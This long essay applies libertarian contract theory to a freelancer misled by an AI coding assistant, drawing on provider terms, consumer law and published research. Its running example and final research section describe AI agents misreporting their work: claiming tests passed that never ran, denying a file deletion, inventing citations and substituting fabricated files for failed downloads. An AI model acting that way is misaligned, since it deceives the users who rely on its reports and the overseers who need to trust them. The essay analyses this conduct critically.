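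The economist Bryan Caplan thinks none of this is necessary. Will Wilkinson, a former follower of Rand and Rothbard, had written that the "or" in "force or fraud" amounts to an admission that fraud is not force. Caplan replied on Econlib that if you offer him a projector for $2,000 and hand him a box of straw, you are using his money without his consent, because he consented only to a trade for a projector. He compares this to skilful pickpocketing, which also involves no violence and which the victim may never notice. Child would point out that a pickpocket makes no offer. Wilkinson responded in the comments that Caplan had arbitrarily stretched the meaning of "coercion", and that someone still has to say which actions count as genuine consent. Wilkinson is right about the ordinary meaning of the word, but a libertarian can give it up and keep the rule against using people's property without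 permission. It is harder for a libertarian to avoid the question of what counts as genuine consent.

### A condition in place of a purchase

Kinsella briefly answers Child and Ferguson by name. He writes that libertarianism "already prohibits fraud and does not need patching with external theories", and bases this claim on his account of conditional transfers. He does not work through the regress, so it is worth trying his account on Ferguson's car.

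Ferguson himself says that B agrees to buy the car "on the condition that it is in good working order". If this is a condition on ownership of the money, the $1,000 becomes A's only if the car works. The car doesn't work, so B still owns the money. A can insist that his assurance was sincere, that the condition is satisfied and that he never lies to customers, but the condition is about the car, so further lies cannot satisfy it. This stops the regress that arose when B tried to buy the truth, because she no longer needs anything from A that he could fake.

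The regress could start again if A talked B out of the condition. He might offer the car "as is" for $900 and falsely say that he has just had the engine rebuilt. If B agrees to pay whatever the car's condition, she has waived her protection because of a lie. A court might find that the remark about the engine was itself one of the terms. But if she really attached no condition to the payment, the $900 belongs to A even though he lied. Kinsella's account ends the regress partly by leaving such a buyer with no claim.

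Critics may still suspect that Kinsella assumes what he needs to prove, that a deceived person has not consented. Some of his wording invites that suspicion. In his 2006 post he says that a victim of fraud "did not give genuine consent", and in a comment on Caplan's post he speaks of misrepresentation that "vitiates" consent. Child had already made this objection to Rand. He argued that if "consent" means informed consent, she has built the conclusion into the word, and if it means agreement without force or threats, the victim did consent. Child avoids calling trades "voluntary" for the same reason.

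Treating consent as conditional avoids this problem. A host who invites a friend to stay on Saturday has given valid consent, but it does not cover a stay on Friday. Likewise, Karen's consent to pay $20 for sound apples is valid but does not extend to paying $20 for rotten ones. This argument does not rely on the idea that deceit invalidates consent, and it gives the same result if Ethan honestly believes the apples are good.

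That last feature also gives an answer to Steiner. Whether the money A holds still belongs to B depends on the state of the car, not on A's intentions. A's knowledge determines only whether he is a thief, much as a killer's intention separates murder from manslaughter. This answer works less well if the condition is that A must not *knowingly* sell B a bad car, because A's state of mind then helps determine who owns the money.

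Kinsella can also distinguish the car salesman's lies from fraud. Hardly anyone buys a car on condition that the salesman prefers red, and people who haggle expect bluffing about the lowest price. A lie affects title only when it concerns a condition the owner placed on the payment. This test is less arbitrary than an extra rule against fraud because it follows from the owner's control over what she gives away.

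Kinsella's theory leaves a great deal to custom. In a letter in Kinsella (2025), *Libertarian Answer Man*, a reader imagines Robinson Crusoe meeting enough people for private property to begin, before there are shared norms to fill in unstated terms. The reader suspects that fraud would not exist there unless the parties had expressly made honesty a condition. That seems to follow from the theory, so Child is partly right. The two basic rights do not rule out a trade in which the buyer takes every risk of being lied to. Two people could agree to such a trade, or live somewhere that treats it as normal. Jack can get his cow back if people who trade cows for beans ordinarily understand that the seller's description of the beans is part of the deal. The freelancer needs a similar understanding between users and the companies that sell them assistants.

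## What a user of an assistant is led to expect

When the freelancer subscribed, she and the provider never discussed whether the assistant's reports had to be true. Any such condition on her payment would have to come from what each side could take for granted about the other. The evidence for such a condition is mixed. Providers warn users in writing that an assistant may be wrong, but they also sell it as a capable helper and publish rules under which it should not deceive anyone.

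### Filling the gaps in an agreement

Kinsella argues that no contract can cover everything because language is imprecise and nobody can foresee every dispute. People therefore use default rules to interpret each agreement, and these rules apply unless someone contradicts them. Civil-law lawyers call them suppletive law. In Kinsella's view, a written contract is only evidence of what the parties agreed to, so custom and context can fill gaps in the document and can also be evidence against what it says.

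Kinsella treats good faith as one of the defaults. When a dispute arises over something the parties never addressed, a court can ask what they would have agreed to if they had foreseen it. He thinks we can safely presume that both would have agreed to deal in good faith. Nobody would announce at the outset that he intended otherwise, and if somebody did, the deal would probably fall through.

Suppose the freelancer had asked before paying whether the assistant might claim to have run tests it never ran. A salesperson who answered "Yes, and that's fine" would have lost the sale. A more realistic answer is "It shouldn't, and we train it not to, but we can't rule it out," and she might well have subscribed after hearing it. Under Kinsella's test, it is therefore clear how the assistant ought to behave, but much less clear who pays when it misbehaves. The provider could add that it would never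 have offered the service for $20 if each false report cost it the fee. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, takes a similar line on its liability in general. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) state that it would not offer its services on those terms without the limits they contain.

The assistant is not a party to the contract, and the provider's staff may be entirely honest with the freelancer while the assistant misreports its work. The default of good faith therefore covers the assistant's reports only if they are part of what the provider is selling. For this kind of product they seem to be, because the freelancer learns about nearly everything she pays for by reading them.

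Kinsella uses good faith only to help work out what a customer accepted. He contrasts his default with a provision of the German Civil Code that voids standard terms if, contrary to good faith, they unreasonably disadvantage the other party. A German court can apply that provision even to a term the customer did accept. On Kinsella's view, if the freelancer had knowingly agreed to pay for invented test results, she would have no claim, even if the bargain was a bad one.

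### What providers put in writing

If the freelancer has a $20 individual plan, the provider's consumer terms probably apply to her, even though she uses the assistant for work. Anthropic, for instance, applies its consumer terms to its Free, Pro and Max plans, including its coding tool when people use it through those plans. Separate terms cover business plans and developers who build on its models.

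Anthropic's consumer terms, effective 8 October 2025, distinguish *outputs* (the assistant's replies) from *actions* (such as changing software or processing data for the user). Anthropic warns that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies even if they appear accurate" and that actions "may not be error free or operate as you intended". The user agrees not to rely on either "without independently confirming their accuracy".

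OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, focuses on answers. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, it warns that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts". Users must evaluate output before they use or share it, and they agree not to treat it as "a sole source of truth". Both companies supply their services "as is", make users bear the risk of using them and, with few exceptions, refuse refunds.

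For features that let ChatGPT act on its own, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make the user responsible for the actions it takes on her behalf and for reviewing them. The terms do not address false reports by the assistant about what it did.

Google has no separate contract for its assistant, Gemini. According to Loyal Agents, a project that catalogues providers' terms, Gemini falls under Google's general terms of 22 May 2024, which include an "as is" disclaimer, a warning about professional advice and a cap on liability.

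Business customers get stricter terms. OpenAI makes them "solely responsible" for evaluating whether output is accurate. Anthropic leaves them to decide whether outputs suit their purposes and requires them to tell their own users about the outputs' limitations. Some deployers write the warning into their contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the customer acknowledges that factual assertions in outputs "may be false, incomplete, misleading" or out of date. If the freelancer had bought her tool from a web-hosting firm, she might have received the provider's warning through that firm.

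These clauses are typical. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as of 6 November 2025. Two annotators examined each set of terms from an EU consumer's point of view, using a list of 59 questions. They found no assurance of accuracy or quality in any set, and free and paying users received the same disclaimers. Only Google's European terms lacked explicit "as is" wording.

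They also found that no provider clearly described what its service does. This weakens the case of a provider that relies on its written terms alone. If those terms were the whole agreement, the freelancer would have paid $20 for an unspecified service, and an assistant that returned blank pages would have met the agreement. OpenAI does state that its terms, apart from any terms for particular services, are the entire agreement. Anthropic leaves the description of a subscription to the order process, so a customer has to look outside the terms to learn what she is buying.

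ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also display a short on-screen notice that the assistant can make mistakes, usually with advice to check its answers. The freelancer would see this notice whenever she typed a request, so it is not fine print.

### Whether the warnings defeat the condition

A provider could argue that, given all these warnings, the freelancer paid for whatever the assistant produced, true or false. Like the owner who posts a no-trespassing sign in Kinsella's example, providers have told people not to rely on the usual presumption. "All 40 tests passed" is an output, and the freelancer agreed that outputs may be wrong and that she would confirm them herself. Anthropic and OpenAI also disclaim any warranty that might arise from trade usage or the parties' earlier dealings, which is how custom would normally make truthfulness a condition of the contract.

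People do make contracts of that kind. Kinsella cites an article of the Louisiana Civil Code on the "sale of a hope", under which a fisherman may sell the haul of his net before he throws it. The sale is valid even if the net comes up empty. Much of what people buy from an assistant resembles this. A user who asks what is causing a bug, or how many people lived in Leeds in 1850, knows that the answer may be wrong, and if it is, she has still received the attempt she paid for.

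But the fisherman has to throw the net. If he stays in the harbour and tells the buyer that the net came up empty, the buyer has not had the chance he paid for. The freelancer accepted the risk that the assistant would choose its tests badly or misread the results. It is much harder to read any of these clauses as her agreement to pay for 40 tests the assistant never ran.

The advice to check also works differently in the two cases. She can look up the population of Leeds in another source, but there may be no other source for the test report. The service is still useful if she has to check some facts elsewhere. If the warning also covered invented work, she would have to run the tests herself after paying for the assistant to run them.

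The dispute is about what the freelancer agreed to pay for, not how the false report came about. The provider can fairly reply that the process that produces a wrong date can also produce "All 40 tests passed", and OpenAI explains inaccurate output by the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". To an engineer, these may be the same kind of failure. A delivery firm's false "delivered" notice might likewise come from a software fault, but its customers would still not have agreed to pay for parcels that never left the depot.

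Anthropic's clause on actions is the provider's best evidence, because it covers work as well as answers. Read literally, it and the clause on outputs also cover a false report about the work. The wording seems broad enough to rule out a condition that *every* statement the assistant makes about its own work must be true. If the assistant had run the tests and misread a garbled log, the freelancer could hardly complain that she hadn't been warned.

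A narrower condition can still hold despite the warnings, namely that a report of work must come from work the assistant actually did. A mistaken report of a real test run meets this condition, but a report of a test that was never run does not, even if the database happens to be sound. The condition doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge or intentions, so using it to explain fraud isn't circular, as using a condition of "no fraud" would be. The warnings still matter under this condition because users bear the risk of honest error.

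The assistant's false denial that it deleted the log file is an account of its own actions, and it fails the condition if it was not based on any record of what the assistant did. The citation of an invented manual page is partly an ordinary factual claim that the page exists, which the accuracy warnings plainly cover. It also implies that the assistant drew on the page, which is a claim about its work. Her complaint about the citation is therefore weaker than her complaint about the tests.

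### Terms that nobody expects

A provider might try to remove even the narrower condition by adding a clause that lets the assistant claim to have done work it has not done. Most users would click "I agree" without reading it. Kinsella thinks such a click would not amount to consent, because a customer assumes the usual presumptions apply, and a vendor who slips a surprising term into the small print knows or should know this. If the vendor then takes or uses the customer's property under that term, Kinsella calls it a type of theft by trick, and so fraud.

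The words "or should know" set a looser standard than his account of the rotten apples, where Ethan is a thief because he knows the $20 is not his. A careless vendor who copied his terms from a competitor may never have thought about what his customers expect. Under the standard used for the apples, he would owe the money back but would not be a thief. It is not obvious why the standard for theft should be lower for fine print.

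Kinsella cites Barnett in support, who holds that a person who clicks "I agree" accepts unread terms "that are not radically unexpected". Under Barnett's rule, an unread cancellation fee might bind a customer who disliked it, because such fees are common. Kinsella says he shares this view, though "unexpected" by itself could exclude more terms than "radically unexpected". The difference hardly matters for a clause about invented reports, because few people would hire a tester whose terms allowed him to skip the tests.

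Barnett's rule does enforce the disclaimers that providers already use. Accuracy warnings and "as is" clauses are too common to be radically unexpected, so under the rule they bind even users who never opened the document. Anthropic says it prints its disclaimer in capitals "to make sure that you see it". Many people don't read terms at all, according to studies that Pandit and colleagues cite, but the disclaimer would bind them anyway. The freelancer therefore can't use the fine-print argument to escape the warnings, but she can use it to stop the provider from stretching them to cover something she had no reason to expect.

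Microsoft's terms for its assistant, Copilot, included a surprising clause that described it as being "for entertainment purposes only". Users noticed the clause, according to ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'*, and similar wording had been there since 2023. Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase dated from Copilot's early days as a search companion in Bing and that it would change it. Meanwhile, The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026) pointed out that the company had been pitching Copilot as an indispensable AI co-worker. The $30 business plan may fall under other terms, which would weaken the contrast. Even so, Microsoft conceded that the clause no longer matched how people used the product, and that concession would be more useful than the clause to a court deciding what subscribers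 had agreed to buy.

### Advertising and the published honesty rules

Providers market assistants as general-purpose tools while also advertising particular uses. Pandit and colleagues think this probably leads consumers to assume the provider designed the service for those uses, and they note that EU consumer law treats advertising as one influence on a decision to buy. Evers would give advertising little weight, because he denies that an expectation binds the person who induced it. Advertising can still help to identify what the seller sold. The word "radio" on a box describes the product as well as raising the buyer's hopes, and an advertisement for an assistant that "runs your tests and reports the results" would also describe the product. Calling an assistant a "co-worker" is vaguer. It suggests someone who makes mistakes but doesn't report a day's work they never did, though a court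 could reasonably dismiss the word as a slogan.

More specific evidence comes from the rules that providers publish for their models. In Claude's constitution, released in January 2026, Anthropic says Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, even with white lies. Anthropic also asks Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what it did and did not do, and about its mistakes. Since February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec has included a default rule against misleading users, whether by making false statements or by withholding important information, and a request that the assistant be open about its own actions. Users can change some of this, for example by asking the assistant to play a character.

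Both companies thus accept that a model will get facts about the world wrong, but hold that it should not give a false account of its own work. The freelancer's narrower condition is based on much the same distinction.

She probably never read either document, however. If unread fine print cannot bind her, it would be inconsistent to say that an unread honesty rule promised her something. The rules are more useful as evidence of how a provider would have answered if she had asked about invented test results, which is the kind of evidence Kinsella's test requires. A provider that has published a rule against misreporting cannot plausibly claim that it would have insisted on permission to misreport.

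The rules providers impose on others are consistent with this. Anthropic forbids customers to use its services "to deceive any person". OpenAI requires people who publish customised versions of ChatGPT to keep the information about those versions "complete, accurate, and not misleading". These clauses protect the companies as much as anyone, so they are only modest evidence of a shared understanding. Still, it would be odd for a provider to demand honesty from its users and deny that they could expect honesty in return.

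In its consumer terms, Anthropic describes itself as working to build "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" systems, and a few pages later it disclaims any warranty of reliability. The two statements are compatible, since a company can sincerely try to make an assistant reliable without promising that it has succeeded. The honesty rules show that truthful reporting is part of what providers are trying to sell, but not that a user pays *on condition* of getting it. The case for that further claim rests mainly on how little a test report is worth to her if no test was run.

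### If everybody already knows

Many people who use assistants for programming have caught one claiming to have done something it hadn't. A provider could use this against the freelancer, because Kinsella's defaults come from custom and context, and customs change. The provider could argue that if users know assistants invent test results and keep paying, that possibility is part of what they buy, and even Barnett's rule can't help someone whose bargain contained only what everyone expected.

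The argument confuses two senses of "expect", which can mean predicting a practice or accepting it as part of the deal. Karen may know that some stallholders at the market sell rotten apples, and so expect to be cheated now and then, but she still doesn't agree to pay for rotten apples. If knowing the risk counted as agreement, every well-known swindle would become lawful once enough people had heard of it.

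People do sometimes accept certain falsehoods, though. Buyers and sellers who haggle both bluff about their limits, and neither apologises when the other finds out. If providers and users treated false test reports the same way, the condition would disappear. They don't seem to. Providers publish rules against misreporting and describe it as a fault to fix, and a freelancer who discovers a false report complains that the assistant lied to her, rather than accepting it as she would a bluff. That could change. A provider might sell a cheap assistant and openly state that its progress reports are unreliable guesses, and a customer who bought it knowing this would have no claim.

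What a particular buyer knows can also matter more than what is generally known. If Karen has looked into this bucket and seen the rot, she cannot say later that she paid on condition that the apples were sound. A freelancer who discovers in March that the assistant never runs its tests, and renews in April without complaint, is closer to Karen's position than someone who has only read that this happens. She may reply that she renewed because she expected the provider to fix the fault, or because the assistant was good at other jobs. Both replies explain why she paid, but the second also suggests that she was no longer paying on condition that the test reports were true.

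### The same report under consumer law

Kinsella's argument does not depend on any statute. The legal philosopher Frank van Dun claimed that without trademark law, a customer who bought a knockoff burger could not complain of fraud. Kinsella replied that exchange requires only that people can communicate and identify what they are consenting to. Legislators and courts have also had to decide what buyers may take for granted, and their decisions are a partial check on claims about custom.

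Under the UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015, every consumer contract for a service includes a term that the trader will use reasonable care and skill, and the trader cannot contract out of it. What a trader tells a consumer about the service also becomes a term if she takes it into account when deciding to buy or when making a later decision about the service. "All 40 tests passed" could become a term in this way if a court treated the assistant's words as the trader's, as a Canadian tribunal did with an airline's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). But the Act also allows a trader to qualify a statement on the same occasion, so the notice beside the chat box might count against her. A court would first have to decide whether a subscription is a service or digital content, for which the Act has separate rules.

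The freelancer faces a more basic obstacle, because the Act protects people who buy mainly for purposes outside their trade, and she bought the assistant for work. Someone who bought the same plan to organise family photographs would have a stronger claim under it. A title-transfer theorist has no reason to distinguish between them, because both can attach conditions to the money they hand over.

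The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent. In February 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had sold subscriptions to what it called a robot lawyer. The FTC said the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence. The case shows that an American regulator will hold an AI company to its advertising, but it did not address whether the chatbot had misreported its own work.

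In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company and ChatGPT had both warned of errors and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact. Riehl had access to the actual complaint and soon found that the claim was wrong. A provider could cite the decision to argue that a user who has seen the warnings cannot simply assume that output is true. The freelancer could answer that she had no document to compare with the assistant's report, that she believed it, and that she was paying for it. Unlike Walters, she is also in a dispute over her own money rather than her reputation with someone else.

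In *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2024) searched European law for such a duty and found only limited ones, mostly for particular sectors and institutions. They propose a new duty on providers, mainly because of what they call careless speech. This is confident output with subtle errors and misleading references that does little harm each time but gradually damages shared knowledge. Such a duty would cover the invented manual page at least as well as the invented tests. A title-transfer theorist would still object, because the duty would bind a provider whose customers had knowingly agreed to buy guesses.

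## Which payments a false report could affect

Ethan lies about his apples before Karen pays, so the lie can prevent her $20 from becoming his. But suppose the freelancer paid $20 for the month on 1 March, and the assistant falsely told her on 20 March that all 40 tests had passed. The provider may already have owned her money for almost three weeks. A lie can prevent only a transfer that depends on it, so the strength of her claim varies with how she pays.

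### Four ways to pay for the same job

Individuals usually pay a monthly subscription for an assistant, while developers usually pay according to the amount of text their programs send and receive. Some sellers charge by result. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging businesses 99 cents for each enquiry that its assistant, Fin, resolved.

The prices below are invented. In this example, the freelancer pays on the narrower condition that any report of work must be based on work the assistant actually did.

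| Payment | When the money becomes the provider's | When the false report comes | How much of her money the provider holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 on completion | When the job is done | Before she pays | $150, or the share for the tests |
| $6 for usage | As the assistant works | After nearly all the usage | About 10 cents |
| $20 renewal on 1 April | When she pays | Before she pays | None, unless she made the report's truth a condition of renewing |
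| $20 in advance on 1 March | When she pays | 19 days after she pays | None, unless the two sides agreed on its return |

Payment on completion fits the theory best. As with Karen's painter, the money changes owner only if the work has been done. When the freelancer reads the report, the $150 is still in her account. She pays because she believes the report, but the tests never ran, so the provider gets possession of the money without title to it. If she had discovered the lie before paying, the provider would have had none of her money.

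The provider may still have earned part of the $150, because the assistant did move the database. If it quoted $110 for the move and $40 for the tests, it owns the $110 but is holding $40 that still belongs to her. If it quoted a single price for the whole job, it would have earned nothing under Evers's strict reading of the walk across Brooklyn Bridge. Under a more lenient reading, a court would have to price the tests.

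The same problem arises when a company charges by result. Intercom charged 99 cents for each resolved enquiry, and counted an enquiry as resolved if the customer said so or left without asking for more help. A false answer could therefore trigger the fee, because a customer who believes it also leaves. Whether the fee belongs to Intercom depends on whether the business agreed to pay for solved problems or for conversations that end without a further request for help.

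Under usage charges, the freelancer pays for the computing the assistant uses. Suppose $5.90 of her $6 paid for moving the database and 10 cents paid for writing the report. The 40 tests cost her nothing because they never ran. She received the usage she paid for, except perhaps the 10 cents' worth that produced an invented report. If the $6 was instead the price of the finished task, her claim would be like the $150 claim, but smaller.

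April's $20 renewal pays for April's service, so by itself a lie about March's tests has no more effect on title than the car salesman's lie about preferring red. This holds even though the lie about the tests comes before the renewal payment and helps to cause it.

A lie can invalidate a later transfer if the owner has said what the transfer depends on. Kinsella imagines a man who will give his niece a car only if she is enrolled in college. She falsely says that she is and takes the car, but she does not own it. The freelancer would need to have said something similar, such as "I'll renew only if those tests really ran". She would also need to show that telling the assistant counted as telling the provider. If both were true, the whole $20 would still be hers. With automatic renewal, she says nothing on 1 April. Ferguson's proposal would protect her more, because it invalidates consent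 obtained through a wrongful lie, whether or not the lie concerns a condition.

The argument that a false report affects a payment is weakest for the prepaid subscription, because the provider took the fee 19 days before the report. In an early draft of his restatement, Kinsella denies that money can be "retroactively reclassified" because of a later event.

### Three ways to reach the prepaid fee

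She might rely on a *continuing condition*, which lets the provider own the money but returns title to her if something later goes wrong. Kinsella's restaurant loan contains one. A subscription agreement could include one that returns title to the customer if the assistant reports work it did not do. The provider would then own the $20 until 20 March, when title would return to her.

The restaurant lender has an advantage over the freelancer because his condition concerns what the borrower does with the money, so it takes effect while the borrower still has it. A false test report has no connection with where her $20 is, and the provider may have spent it weeks earlier. Kinsella says a lender can protect himself by leaving the money with an escrow agent, a third party who releases it only for approved purposes. If an agent held the freelancer's fee until 31 March, she would be better protected,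 but she would in effect be paying on completion.

She and the provider would also have to decide how much money is returned, since the theory does not determine the amount. It could be the whole $20, $7.74 for the 12 days from 20 March to the end of the month, or 65 cents for the day of the false report.

Neither difficulty arises if the provider deceived her at the time of sale. If it told her before 1 March that its assistant runs every test it reports, and knew this was false, it was in Ethan's position when it took her money. The whole $20 would still be hers, or $120 if she had paid for six months because of the same claim. But the deceit would then be the provider's lie about its product rather than the assistant's lie about her database. The invented test results would help show that the sales claim was false, but not that anyone at the provider knew this on 1 March.

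Finally, the lie may have hidden her right to a refund. Kinsella says that if a customer pays $30 in advance for a manicure, the salon can agree to transfer $30 to her if it fails to finish. The original $30 belongs to the salon permanently, and the refund comes from whatever money the salon has at the time. This arrangement suits a subscription better than a continuing condition does, because nobody has to trace the original $20.

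Suppose the provider had agreed to refund $20 for any month in which its assistant skipped part of a job. The missing tests would then entitle her to $20, but the false report would keep her from asking for it. If she had 14 days to claim and learned the truth on day 20, the false report would cost her the refund if the provider could rely on the deadline. The default of good faith would presumably prevent that.

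Anthropic and OpenAI refuse refunds with few exceptions, so most subscribers may have no right to a refund that a false report could conceal. A court might still find an implied right. Kinsella considers an honest trader who swaps bad apples for oranges and eats the oranges before anyone notices the problem. The other trader cannot get the oranges back and has to ask for some other payment. Kinsella concludes that even a simple agreement contains "a large number of implied auxiliary backup conditional title transfers". With enough of these, the theory could justify almost any refund, but it would then be hard to predict which ones. It is also hard to read an implied refund into an agreement that expressly rules refunds out.

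A no-refund clause protects a provider less if it lied to make the sale. The clause lets the provider keep money it owns, but if the lie prevented ownership of the payment from passing to the provider, the customer is asking for the return of her own property.

### Whether keeping money can be theft

Dominiak and Fegley (2022), in *Contract Theory, Title Transfer, and Libertarianism*, raise a more general objection. They argue that if one side hands something over and the other later fails to do or give what it agreed to, that failure never in itself violates anyone's property rights. If they are right, no default can be the kind of theft that Rothbard says makes a contract enforceable.

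They test the claim on Rothbard's example of a loan, in which Smith gives Jones $1,000 and Jones agrees to pay $1,100 a year later but doesn't. Rothbard's wording sometimes suggests that Jones has stolen the $1,000 and sometimes the $1,100, so they try both.

Suppose the property Jones is accused of keeping is the $1,000 Smith sent him. If Jones has lost the money, he is not keeping anything of Smith's. He also had no duty to look after it, because libertarian property rights require people only to refrain from interfering. If he still has the money, Dominiak and Fegley say, his possession of it is a state, not an act. Smith sent the money himself, and Jones has merely failed to send it back. Rights against interference forbid only acts, so neither a state nor an omission can violate them. Even if keeping the money did violate Smith's rights, Jones could remedy the violation by returning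 $1,000, and he would then have no obligation to pay the $1,100 he agreed to.

If we suppose that Jones stole the $1,100, the problems of lost and kept money return. Borrowers also often sign before they have the sum they will owe, and Jones cannot transfer title to money he does not own.

Dominiak and Fegley accept that Jones would violate Smith's rights by spending money that had become Smith's. But he would owe the same compensation if he had never met Smith and had received the money by mistake, so they infer that the duty to compensate does not come from the agreement.

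Kinsella replied that his critics were attacking a theory he does not hold. He does not treat default as implicit theft, and he calls contracts "effective" rather than binding. In his view, an owner's consent changes who owns a thing, and then everyone, including the previous owner, must respect the new owner's rights. This is a good answer to the comparison with a mistaken payment, because we need the agreement to determine whose money Jones is spending, and Kinsella uses agreements only to determine ownership.

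His reply does not address the claim that merely keeping something is not an act. Elsewhere Kinsella describes a man who lets a potential buyer try his car for a week. If the week ends without payment, the buyer is not yet a thief, because the owner agreed to the trial. The buyer becomes one if he won't return the car or let the owner collect it. Stopping the owner from collecting the car is an act, but leaving $20 in a company's bank account looks more like doing nothing, although the customer still cannot get at the money.

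Dominiak and Fegley argue that, by this reasoning, if Smith's $1,000 is in Jones's mailbox and Smith can reach it only by breaking the box, he may not do so, even though the money is his. They present this as a problem for libertarians, who they think would do better to treat promises as binding. A libertarian could instead give up the premise that keeping another person's property never violates the owner's rights. Most people, libertarians included, would sooner reject that premise than accept that a neighbour could keep a borrowed hammer forever as long as he left it in a drawer.

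The objection applies to some of the freelancer's payments but not others. Dominiak and Fegley set fraud aside, noting only that libertarians may have trouble explaining it, but they agree that *taking* someone's property without consent violates the owner's rights. A provider usually charges a stored card. If it charges $150 for a job whose condition has failed, it takes money the freelancer did not agree to give, so the objection does not apply. If she sends the $150 by bank transfer, the provider only receives it, and on their view it does nothing wrong until it spends the money. It is hard to believe that whether the provider wrongs her by accepting the money depends on who starts the payment.

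Any disputed part of the $6 follows the same pattern. The April renewal is also a card charge, but the objection makes no difference to it, because her consent was valid unless she had set a condition. The objection matters most for the March fee. The provider took that fee with her consent, so a continuing condition or a refund would help her only if keeping her money afterwards could violate her rights. A claim of deceit at the time of sale avoids this problem, because it means she never validly agreed to the charge on 1 March.

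### Losses beyond the fee

Suppose the move corrupted the shop's customer records and rebuilding them costs $4,000. The freelancer didn't ask for a bond, so under the title-transfer theory her contract entitles her to none of the $4,000. A court could hardly imply a bond, because a company that charges $20 a month and limits its liability in writing would not have agreed to risk that much.

Dominiak and Fegley think such results defeat the purpose of contracts. They imagine a homeowner who pays premiums to a fire brigade that only has to refund the premiums if it fails to put out a fire. When the house is burning, the brigade could demand a new price as high as the value of everything inside. An AI provider would also face a penalty far smaller than the harm, though it is not extorting anyone. Competition and reputation would restrain the provider somewhat, but Dominiak and Fegley answer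 that if these were enough, nobody would need courts to enforce contracts.

Rothbard held that a thief should pay double, once to return what he took and once more because he deprived someone else of it. If the provider kept the $150 when a condition of the payment was unmet, but did not steal it, it would owe $150. Proving theft would raise that to $300, still far less than $4,000.

The freelancer may have a better claim that does not depend on the contract. Kinsella separates contract, in which owners transfer property by agreement, from tort, in which aggression or negligence gives the victim a right to some of the wrongdoer's property. He gives the example of a patient who agrees to have his appendix out and whose surgeon also removes another organ. The freelancer let the assistant change files on her server to move a database. If deleting the log file went beyond that permission, it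 would have been a misuse of her server even if the assistant had admitted it. She did agree to the move, so for the corrupted records she would have to show negligence.

The false report probably did more damage than the faulty move. If the assistant had admitted that it had not run the tests, she might have run them herself that evening, found the corruption and restored a backup for $100. The other $3,900 in damage arose because she believed the report and kept using the new database. In Kinsella's theory, people rely on what others tell them at their own risk, so the lie gives her no claim to that $3,900 unless the provider had agreed to cover it.

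## How often assistants misreport their work, sources and actions

Whether the false test report the freelancer received affects who owns her money does not depend on how many other customers receive one, but frequency still matters to the argument. A provider that advertises reliable reports while knowing that its assistant often makes up what it reports is in a position close to Ethan's when it makes the sale. The more common false reports are, the less plausible it is that a provider selling a $20 subscription would have agreed to return money for each one.

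Researchers often measure false reports by giving an assistant a task it cannot complete, then comparing what it tells the user with what it did. This gives exact rates, but for situations that ordinary users may rarely encounter. Evidence from ordinary use is mostly complaints, which show that false reports happen but not how often. Much of the research is about *agents*, assistants that carry out a task over many steps by opening files, running programs or searching the web.

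### Finished tasks and passed tests

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested agents built on 11 models with 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. They borrowed the idea of upward deception from research on employees who hide bad news from their managers. The instructions were ordinary, such as reading a file and answering a question about it, and nobody encouraged the agents to lie. But the researchers had made every task impossible to complete as asked. For example, a file might fail to open, or a document the agent was supposed to download might not exist.

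They define upward deception by comparing two judgements. Let *g* be the user's goal, τ the full record of the agent's actions and *R* its final report. Φ(τ, *g*) is 1 if the record shows that the agent achieved the goal and 0 if it does not. Φ(*R*, *g*) is the judgement a reader would reach from the report alone. Deception occurs when Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(τ, *g*), which means that the report scores 1 and the record scores 0. In the freelancer's case, "All 40 tests passed" scores 1 and the record scores 0. The definition does not mention what the agent knew or intended.

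OpenAI's GPT-5 judged the replies by answering simple questions about each one, such as whether it mentioned the failure. An agent counted as honest if it openly guessed or labelled an invented file as a placeholder.

| What was wrong | What the researchers counted | Average | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could not open the file | An answer that did not mention this | 63% | 27.5% and 97.5% |
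| The file did not contain the answer | An answer that did not mention this | 76% | 55% and 90% |
| The agent had no download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72% | 30% and 97.5% |
| The agent had no download tool | An invented file in place of the download | 22% | 5% and 42.5% |
| The document did not exist | No mention of the failed download | About 60% | 0% and 82.5% |
| The document did not exist | An invented file in place of the download | About 45% | 0% and 70% |

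The highest rates include cases in which an agent failed to disclose something. An agent that answers a question about a file without saying that it never opened the file has implied something false, but it may not have stated anything false. Child's weak fraud standard would probably allow that. An invented medical record, saved under the name of the one the user asked for, is much closer to the freelancer's invented test results. The rates of 22% and 45% are therefore better guides to cases like the freelancer's than the higher rates are.

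GPT-5 did unusually well when the document did not exist. It often wrote a substitute but always said it was synthetic. But when the download tool was missing, it did not mention the problem in 72.5% of tasks. Guo and colleagues think its good results probably come from OpenAI's training against deception. If so, the training worked much better in one situation than in a very similar one.

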